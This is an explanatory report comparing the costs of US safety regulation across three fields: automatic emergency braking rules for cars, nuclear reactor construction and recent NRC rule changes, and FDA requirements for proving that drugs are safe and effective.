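The current dispute is about automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Carmakers adopted the technology before there was a rule requiring it. *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that 20 companies agreed in 2016 to make it standard on nearly all vehicles by 2022. By late 2023, all 20 had installed it in at least 95 percent of their vehicles.

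Meanwhile, in 2021, Congress had ordered NHTSA to set a minimum performance standard. NHTSA's May 2024 rule is much more demanding than the voluntary agreement. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule's main requirements are that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA first proposed giving carmakers three years to comply but then gave them five, so the deadline for most is September 2029.

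NHTSA put the rule's cost at $354 million a year and its net benefits at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Americans buy roughly 15 to 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so NHTSA's estimate works out to about $23 per vehicle. The figure is low because most vehicles already have the basic equipment, and it covers only the improvement the rule requires. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than the total cost of side air bags.

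The industry says the rule will make vehicles more expensive, but its main objection is that carmakers can't meet the standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents companies including General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, argues that requiring cars to avoid collisions at up to 62 miles per hour is unrealistic. It warns that cars would brake unpredictably and that companies might stop selling some models. An estimate of $23 per vehicle would be much too low if it left out models that companies had to withdraw.

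The Alliance petitioned NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024 and won only minor changes that November. It sued in January 2025, days before the Trump administration took office. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argued that NHTSA had already shown the standard was feasible, and that carmakers had five years to improve their weaker systems. The court put the case on hold in February while the government reviewed the rule.

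On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had difficulty avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then be barred from selling them. Safety advocates called the extension an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

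The test results give some support to the industry's claim that today's systems fall short, but they don't show that carmakers couldn't meet the standard by 2029. The extension is still a proposal open to public comment, although the press release's title describes it as a decision. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA makes the extension final.

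## Estimating the cost of nuclear safety rules

American carmakers took half a century to reach an attributable safety cost of about 6 percent, whereas the cost of building an American nuclear plant more than quadrupled in about eight years. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) found that plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity in 1982 dollars, and those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. Tighter safety rules caused some of this increase, but researchers have argued for more than 40 years about how much.

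### Overnight cost and the cost of delay

A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost to build if construction took one night. It includes land, labour, materials and equipment but not interest. A utility borrows money for years before the plant sells any electricity, so the full cost also depends on how long construction takes.

Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $4 billion, and the utility spends the money evenly during construction and pays 8 percent interest. The total comes to about $4.9 billion if construction takes five years and $6.0 billion if it takes ten. A delay at the end adds more, because interest accrues on the whole debt. If the utility spends all the money in five years and then waits another five for permission to operate, it owes about $7.2 billion.

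However, the Energy Information Administration attributed about $1,800 of the $2,400 increase per kilowatt to higher overnight costs and only $600 to interest and price increases during construction, so delay wasn't the main reason costs rose. Borrowing was unusually cheap at the time, and the rate on reactor construction loans was negative after inflation in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

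In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, the energy economist Komanoff (1985) argued that most savings from faster construction are illusory. At 10 percent interest, customers are no better off paying $3.0 billion for a plant today than $3.3 billion for the same plant in a year. The interest calculation is right, but a late plant also produces no electricity during the delay, and the utility may have to buy power elsewhere.

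### Changing rules in the 1970s

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American reactors since 1975, when it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), the two agencies' guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, separate backup equipment from the main equipment so that one fire couldn't destroy both, and test components under harsher conditions. An industry group estimated that the changes of the 1970s doubled the labour, materials and equipment needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

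Some of this was overdue. Designers of early plants hadn't considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault.

The timing of the changes made them much more expensive. Regulators applied many new requirements to plants that were already under construction, so crews sometimes had to remove finished work. Leaving room for a pipe costs little while a beam is still being designed, but once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut a hole in it, reinforce it or reroute the whole piping system while other crews wait. Builders who didn't know the final design couldn't agree to a fixed price, so they often worked under contracts that reimbursed their costs, which gave them little reason to economize.

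Quality assurance, the testing and record-keeping meant to prove that every part is sound, also added to the cost. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, a worker who needed to move a part slightly to avoid another had to document the conflict and wait days or weeks for an engineer's approval. There were thousands of such changes. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that quality control accounts for 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel. The steel bars in nuclear concrete are the same as those in ordinary concrete, so the extra money pays for documentation and testing.

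In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week because they lacked materials or tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. New rules probably caused much of the redoing, but the shortages look more like the result of ordinary bad management.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation. The 2 million people living within 50 miles received an average of about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a 2024 essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nonetheless stopped issuing licences for a time and introduced hundreds of new requirements, which covered reactors already operating or under construction.

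Estimates of how much the accident added to construction costs vary widely. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that it added 10 percent to the labour costs of a new plant and 15 percent to the cost of materials. The Breakthrough Institute compares reactors completed before the accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The second group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build.

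Both figures could be accurate. The first is for a new plant, whose designers can plan for the requirements, while the second is for plants that builders had to alter during construction. The second figure also includes cost increases that began before 1979, so only part of it is due to the accident.

### What the most detailed study found

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Each time the industry's total capacity doubled, the cost of a new plant rose by about 115 percent. Official forecasts usually assume that costs fall by 1 to 10 percent with each doubling as builders gain experience.

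Combining data from different designs could mask savings on individual models, so the study also examined the four standard designs that American utilities had built in large numbers. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then used Department of Energy data that divide the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase in the plant's cost came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. This doesn't settle how much regulation contributed, because redrawing a pipe is an indirect cost whether the NRC changed a rule or the first drawing was wrong.

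To examine causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They estimated how much of the increase came from changes in material prices, dimensions and the speed of work, and then used patents, journal papers and other records to judge what caused each change. About 30 percent of the increase came from safety-related interference with construction, such as inspections and quality checks that slowed the crews.

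That 30 percent comes from the containment building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress nevertheless reports that at least 30 percent of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988 was due to regulation, which the study didn't show.

The estimate could also be too low, even for containment. Eash-Gates and colleagues classed design changes as research and development, although some of them were for safety. For example, Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor needs a much thicker steel shell because it relies partly on natural air flow for emergency cooling, which makes it less dependent on its operators.

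### Who blames what

The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, made one of the highest estimates. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) he claimed that regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. He got this figure by multiplying two increases. Longer construction had roughly doubled the final cost during the 1970s, and the labour and materials needed had also roughly doubled. Cohen attributed both increases entirely to regulation, and none of either to poor management or to utilities that slowed construction because demand was weak. Komanoff's point about interest also weakens Cohen's case for the first doubling.

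Komanoff, a critic of the industry, also thought safety rules were the underlying cause of rising costs. He calculated that real costs had risen about sixfold between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, and blamed new and more strictly applied requirements, together with managers who failed to cope with them. He and Cohen disagreed mainly about whether the rules were necessary.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that regulation was the main reason costs rose, citing two jumps that each followed a major change in the rules. The first came after a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which forced regulators to apply a new environmental law to reactors. Plants finished under the resulting rules took over two years longer and cost about 25 percent more, though part of that increase was for environmental review rather than safety. The second jump came after Three Mile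 Island. The institute also accepts that inflation, varied designs and utilities' weak incentive to control costs contributed.

Other researchers emphasize management. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves had lower costs and learned more from experience. It couldn't isolate the effect of regulation, because nobody has a direct measure of how much regulation a plant faced.

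Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on management in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They used government cost models of two versions of the same American reactor, both entering service in 1987. The version with typical construction experience had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion, compared with $1.46 billion for the well-run version. The typical version therefore cost 74 percent more under the same regulator in the same year.

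In their model, rework accounts for 48 percent of the gap, including interest, and low productivity on site accounts for 30 percent. They attribute about a third of the cost of rework to the regulator, or 17 percent of the whole gap. These shares depend heavily on assumptions. The productivity figure, for instance, comes from the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began decades later.

Good management wouldn't have prevented the whole increase, though. Even before interest, the well-run plant cost roughly $1,100 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, over 50 percent more than plants begun in 1966–67 cost with interest.

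| Source | Increase | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Fourfold | Regulation |
| Komanoff | About sixfold | Safety rules, made worse by poor management |
| Breakthrough Institute | 25 percent after Calvert Cliffs; 2.8 times after Three Mile Island | Mainly regulation |
| Energy Information Administration | From $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt | Regulation and management, not fully separable |
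| Forsyth and colleagues | 74 percent between a good project and a typical one | Rework, low productivity and delay |

The estimate depends on how much of the $2,400 increase per kilowatt safety rules caused. If they caused 30 percent of it, they added $720 to a plant that would otherwise have cost $2,380 per kilowatt, raising its cost by 30 percent. If they caused two-thirds of it, they added $1,600 to a plant that would have cost $1,500, raising its cost by 107 percent. Cohen's quadrupling would mean a 300 percent increase. The lowest estimate is only an illustration, because it takes its 30 percent share from the containment study, but even this estimate is about five times the figure for cars.

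### One design in different countries

Reactors of the same design in different countries offer a partial test of how much the rules cost.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency collected costs for two such designs in *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020). The EPR, a French design, cost about $3,200 per kilowatt at Taishan in China and $8,600 at Flamanville in France. The AP1000 cost about $3,200 at Sanmen in China and $8,600 at Vogtle in the United States.

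More than 60 percent of the French and American cost must have come from something other than the safety equipment in the design, since otherwise these reactors should have been expensive in China too. Lower Chinese wages probably explain much of the difference, along with crews and suppliers that had recent experience.

Regulation could still be part of the difference, because regulators can enforce rules differently and change them at different times. Seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP1000 design, the NRC required it to withstand an aircraft strike. The Institute for Progress reports that people have blamed the resulting changes for delays at Vogtle. The Chinese units used an earlier version of the design.

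Costs have also fallen over time in some countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that costs fell about 40 percent between South Korea's first reactor and its latest. In China, they fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 with French technology to about $1,300 for the newest units. Independent auditors haven't verified most Asian figures, so the size of these declines is uncertain. In France, however, construction costs rose with each new class of reactor, even though one state-owned company built them to standard designs, according to the Breakthrough Institute.

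### Whether the industry absorbed the cost

American utilities cancelled over 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. They had ordered no reactors since 1978, and had cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 ordered since 1975.

Utilities cancelled reactors because of weak demand as well as safety costs. Demand for electricity grew by 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972 but by only 2.6 percent between 1973 and 1982, so utilities needed far fewer new plants of any kind. They cancelled coal plants too, but they cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units, and they still planned to complete 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear. The rising cost of reactors helps explain why they chose coal for much of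 what they did build.

According to Komanoff's figures, a new reactor could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price, because nuclear fuel is cheap. The actual difference was about 5 percent in 1971, 50 percent in 1978, and 100 to 150 percent for plants completed in the 1980s. Utilities had to install pollution controls on coal plants, but these cost much less than complying with the reactor rules. The reactor rules applied equally to every American reactor builder, but a utility could avoid them by building a coal plant.

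Most existing reactors kept running, partly because state regulators let many utilities recover costs from customers. Nuclear power still supplied about 20 percent of American electricity in 2019. So the industry absorbed large safety costs in plants it had already built, but mostly stopped building new ones.

Eash-Gates and colleagues count only two American projects that began construction between the 1990s and 2020. The owners of one, VC Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other, Vogtle, connected two new reactors to the grid in 2023 and 2024, but their expected cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* attributes the recent Western overruns to heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

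Other countries continued to build reactors. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* counts more than 60 conventional reactors under construction, none of them in the United States. Safety rules therefore don't necessarily stop new construction, at least where the government is willing to finance it and builders get regular work.

### Upgrades after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Regulators in many countries then required existing plants to prepare for a long loss of power or cooling.

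The American industry estimates that it has spent about $4 billion on these upgrades, or roughly $40 million for each of its 100 or so reactors. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is $40 per kilowatt, less than 1 percent of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt. Much of the money went on portable pumps and generators, which a utility can buy without rebuilding the plant. The NRC's backfit rule also limits what the agency can require of existing reactors.

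France's audit office reported in 2012 that the state utility EDF expected to spend about €10 billion on its 58 reactors. Half of that money was already in EDF's investment plans, so only the other €5 billion, about €86 million per reactor, was attributable to the new safety requirements.

Japan's upgrades cost much more. By about 2020, the utilities' own estimates added up to roughly 5 trillion yen, or nearly $50 billion, according to press tallies. The utilities also lost years of output while their reactors waited for approval to restart, and they permanently closed about 20 of the 54 reactors they had before the accident, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants.

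### The reversal since 2025

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its regulations completely and license reactors faster. He wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply data centres.

One major change began earlier, in 2019, when Congress ordered the NRC to create a licensing route for new types of reactor. The resulting rule, Part 53, lets developers show that a design is safe by analyzing its risks, whereas older rules impose detailed requirements written for large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 was in the NRC's regulations by October 2026, when the agency amended it.

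The most disputed proposal concerns radiation doses. Under the existing rules, a plant must keep the dose to any member of the public below 100 millirem a year. It must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This second requirement is open-ended, because an operator already far below the limit may still have to show that it couldn't reasonably lower doses further.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA and relying on the dose limits, with stricter precautions as a worker's expected dose approaches the limit. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the agency believes ALARA led to subjective enforcement and to spending without meaningful safety benefits.

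The proposal keeps the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. Trump had ordered the NRC to reconsider the model and to consider fixed limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency rejected the idea of a safe threshold dose because current evidence doesn't support one. In effect, the NRC accepts that doses below the limit carry some risk but would no longer make operators spend money to reduce those doses.

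Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money", as quoted in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer limits will help companies design shielding for new ones.

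The savings may be modest. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, so operators have their own reasons to keep doses down, as the NRC argues in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. The comment period on the rule closed on August 31. In September the NRC announced a broader overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Both appear to have still been proposals in late November.

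The NRC finalized several narrower changes in the autumn. On October 22 it announced a rule that lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programs. Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements. Guidance for applicants followed on November 23. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that critics worried classified data could prevent independent civilian oversight. It also reports that the agency has been losing many of its most experienced staff.

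A second rule, published on November 3, sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. It covers cases announced on or after December 3. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

A third, published on November 17, reduces the role of the independent committee that reviews reactor safety. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17. The NRC expects the change to save $16.1 million in total, less than a thousandth of Vogtle's cost.

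These final rules mostly concern how quickly the NRC reviews an application. They could reduce the cost of delay, but most of the historical increase was in overnight cost, which depends more on what a company has to build and how often the requirements change during construction.

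## Estimating the cost of proving that medicines are safe and effective

Most pills are cheap to make, unlike reactors, where construction is most of the cost. The expensive part is finding a drug that works and proving it to the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it goes on sale. Estimates of what this costs per approved drug differ by a factor of more than three, and none separates what the FDA requires from what companies would do anyway.

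### From the laboratory to approval

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* describes the usual sequence of trials. Phase 1 checks safety in up to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in 100 to 500 patients. Phase 3 usually involves thousands of patients and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. If the results are good, the company applies for approval.

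*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage of development takes and how many drugs get through it.

| Stage | Average people per trial | Months until the next stage | Share that advance | Left from 1,000 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | – | 31 | 68% | 680 |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 17 | 60% | 409 |
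| Phase 2 | 235 | 27 | 36% | 147 |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 26 | 66% | 96 |
| FDA review | – | 16 | 88% | 85 |

The whole process takes just under ten years, and about one drug in 12 succeeds. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share, because that is often when a company first learns whether the drug helps patients. The FDA's review eliminates only 11 of the original 1,000.

### What Congress added in 1962

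Under the 1938 law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA had at most 180 days to reject an application.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. His proposals might well have failed if thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in Europe, hadn't alarmed the public. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) lists the main changes Congress made in 1962. Congress required companies to prove that a drug had the effects they claimed for it, removed the 180-day limit on FDA reviews, and gave the FDA the power to stop or change human trials. For most of the time since, the FDA has expected at least two well-controlled trials showing that a drug works.

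### Four estimates of the cost per drug

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which surveyed drug companies. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used the financial reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. Sertkaya and colleagues built a model from the prices in thousands of contracts for clinical trials. Researchers at the research organization RAND produced the most recent estimate, in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025). They calculated what 268 companies spent for each month that a patient was in a trial, then applied that price to the trials of particular drugs.

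| Study | Sample | Treatment of failures | Cost of capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 drugs from 10 companies | Adds the companies' spending on abandoned drugs | 10.5% | Mean $2.56 billion (2013 dollars) |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 of the 355 drugs approved in 2009–2018 | Divides spending by published success rates | 10.5% | Median $985 million, mean $1.34 billion (2018 dollars) |
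| Sertkaya and colleagues | Model based on data from 2000–2018 | Divides spending by published success rates | 11% | Mean $879 million (2018 dollars) |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 drugs approved in 2019 | Adjusts for published failure rates in each field of medicine | 8.1% | Median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion (2019 dollars) |

The figures for Wouters and colleagues are those first published. A corrected version appears to put the median at about $1.1 billion.

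Some of the disagreement is over whether to use the mean or the median. A few drugs are extremely expensive to develop, which raises the mean far above the median. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million, while the median fell by less than 10 percent. The median is a better guide to what a typical drug costs, while the mean is better for estimating what the whole industry spends.

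Assumptions about failure rates matter at least as much. The original median in Wouters and colleagues' study was $985 million, but it would have been $1.4 billion with more pessimistic success rates, or $688 million without the cost of capital.

The source of the data also matters. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of human trials at $117 million per drug, before counting failures, whereas DiMasi and colleagues put it at $339 million. The higher figure comes from confidential company data that outsiders can't check, and high estimates help drug companies defend their prices. Love (2016) describes DiMasi and both colleagues as industry consultants in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*. The higher figure could still be right, since large companies may run more expensive trials. But the three later studies, which used public filings or data outside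 the companies' control, all found much lower means.

### Direct spending, failures and waiting

The estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues is the easiest to break into components. They estimate that a successful drug costs its developer $173 million in direct spending, including some trials after approval.

The company also has to pay for the drugs that fail. Phase 1 costs about $7 million per drug, but only one in eight drugs that enter it reaches the market, so the company spends about $57 million on phase 1 trials for each approved drug. Phase 3 costs $89 million per drug, and 58 percent of the drugs that enter it succeed, so the cost per approved drug is $154 million. Across all stages, failures raise the total per approved drug from $173 million to $516 million.

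The study also counts the returns that investors gave up while waiting for approval. It assumes they would have earned 11 percent a year after inflation on an equally risky investment. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as about three dollars. Including these lost returns raises the total to $879 million.

| Component | Cost per approved drug | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending on the successful drug | $173 million | 20% |
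| Failures | $343 million | 39% |
| Waiting | $364 million | 41% |

Public Citizen's *Pharmaceutical Research Costs* objects to this last step. The group, which campaigns for lower drug prices, points out that $1.2 billion of the $2.6 billion estimated by DiMasi and colleagues is forgone investment returns that no company spent. But waiting is a real cost to investors, as interest was to utilities that built reactors. The better objection to counting this cost as a burden of regulation is that drug development would take years even if the FDA didn't exist.

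### How much the rules require

Most drugs fail because they don't work or are too toxic, and a company would want to discover that before it built a factory and hired a sales force, even if regulators didn't require it. It would also want some evidence to persuade doctors and insurers, and to defend itself in court. So the full cost of development greatly overstates the cost that regulation adds.

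A narrower measure is the cost of pivotal trials, which the FDA relies on to decide whether a drug works. Thomas Moore and colleagues examined 101 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017 and estimated that the pivotal trials for a typical one cost $48 million. The blog Healthcare Economist replied that the true cost of bringing a drug to market is probably much closer to $2 billion. Both figures could be right, because the $48 million excludes failed drugs, early research and the cost of waiting for a return. If 58 percent of drugs succeed after entering phase 3, including the failures at that stage raises the trial cost to roughly $83 million per approved drug.

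Moore's group had earlier studied the 138 pivotal trials behind the drugs approved in 2015 and 2016, and found that trials cost much more when they met a higher standard of evidence. Trials without a comparison group cost $13.5 million on average, while those that compared the new drug with an existing one cost $48.9 million. Trials that measured whether patients lived longer or avoided events such as heart attacks cost $64.7 million, compared with $24 million for trials that measured a substitute such as blood pressure or tumour size.

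Nobody knows exactly which trials companies would skip if they could, so the table below shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions. It uses figures from Sertkaya and colleagues that include the cost of failures but not the cost of waiting. The last column also uses their finding that the industry spent 17.7 percent of its sales on research and development in 2019.

| What companies do only because of the rules | Cost per approved drug | Increase in development cost | Share of sales |
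|---|---|---|---|
| Half of phase 3 | $77 million | 18% | 2.7% |
| All of phase 3 | $154 million | 43% | 5.3% |
| All three phases | $312 million | 153% | 10.7% |

The last row is an upper limit, because few companies would sell a drug they had never tested on people. The first row is close to the estimate based on pivotal trials. The rules therefore probably add between a fifth and a half to the cost of developing a drug. That added cost is only about 3 to 5 percent of sales, no more than American car standards add to the price of a car. The share of sales is a rough estimate, because companies also spend research money on drugs they already sell.

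Even these costs aren't purely for safety, since companies make phase 3 trials large and long mainly to show that the drug works. A figure for safety alone would be lower. None of these figures account for the drugs that companies never developed or the patients who had to wait.

### Did the 1962 rules improve new drugs?

Sam Peltzman tried to measure both the drugs that the 1962 law kept off the market and the money it saved patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

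Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the law by fitting a statistical model to the years 1948–62. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For later years it predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

Fewer drugs could still have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had often exaggerated their claims before 1962, doctors would have prescribed new drugs eagerly and then stopped. Demand for drugs from before the law should therefore have grown more slowly after launch than demand for later ones. He used the difference to estimate how much money patients had wasted on ineffective drugs, then checked the result against experts' ratings. He found that patients lost far more in benefits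 than they saved in waste, and put the net harm at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs any less common.

There is good evidence that the number of new drugs fell, but how much of the fall is attributed to the law depends on the baseline. Annual introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model explained that drop and predicted a recovery, but it was based on only 15 years of data. If introductions would otherwise have stayed at 27, the law would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year, instead of the 25 estimated using the predicted recovery.

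Britain is a useful comparison because it didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, and in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. That is a relative fall of 54 percent, compared with the 66 percent that Peltzman's model implied for the later years. The comparison may understate the effect of the American law, which could also have reduced the number of British drugs, since many came from companies that hoped to sell them in America.

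The finding about quality is weaker. Peltzman's method assumes that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works. But many patients recover without treatment or feel better after taking a placebo, so doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for decades. This is the main reason for running controlled trials. When the government later reviewed drugs approved before 1962, it found no good evidence for many of their makers' claims. The paper also leaves out any gain in safety.

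There is some evidence that the law hit minor drugs harder than major ones. Peltzman calculated that, a year after launch, important new drugs accounted for 1.58 percent of prescriptions before the law and 0.57 percent afterwards. But he excluded diuretics and oral contraceptives, on the grounds that companies had essentially invented both categories just before 1960. With them included, the share fell only from 1.77 to 1.18 percent. He thought the later drugs in those categories were a by-product of earlier research, which is plausible but hard to prove.

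The rules may also have favoured large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in big multinational firms as regulation raised its cost and risk. If so, the effect didn't last. Sertkaya and colleagues cite a report that small and medium-sized companies accounted for 64 percent of new drugs approved in 2018.

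### The drug lag

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which British patients got many new medicines years before Americans did. Beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, were the most important example. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

Practolol turned out to be a poor choice, because British doctors discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American caution had protected people from practolol, as it had from thalidomide, but it had also delayed Americans' access to other beta blockers that were much safer.

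A regulator can approve a bad drug or delay a good one, and the public notices the first mistake far more easily. People injured by a bad drug can usually be identified, whereas a patient who died because a good drug came late looks like any other patient who died of the disease. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

The lag in approvals has since disappeared. Nicholas Downing and colleagues' *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012) compared new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. The median review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada, and about 64 percent of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe were approved first in the United States. The FDA's requirements may still be costly, because all three regulators demand similar trials and comparing them can't reveal a delay that those trials cause everywhere.

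### Faster reviews and weaker evidence

Congress has repeatedly made approval faster without repealing the 1962 requirement. One method was to fund more reviewers through user fees, which drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992 and which are now more than $4 million for a full application. In return, the FDA aims to decide most applications within about ten months, or six for priority drugs. Before the fees, reviews often took more than two years. The fee is much smaller than the cost of delay. If capital costs 11 percent a year, a company with $500 million tied up in a drug loses about $55 million for each year it waits.

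Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster access to drugs under the early user-fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs reviewed in those years and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues' *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found more safety problems among drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline, which suggests that the agency rushed some decisions. FDA staff disputed that analysis.

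Makers of generic drugs pay separate fees. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that when Congress renewed those fees in 2017 and eased the barriers to generics, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. It also finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine makers still ran trials on tens of thousands of people. They saved time largely by overlapping the stages and starting production early, while governments bore much of the financial risk.

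Regulators can also accept weaker evidence at first. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 under pressure from AIDS patients. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease once it has shown that the drug improves a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

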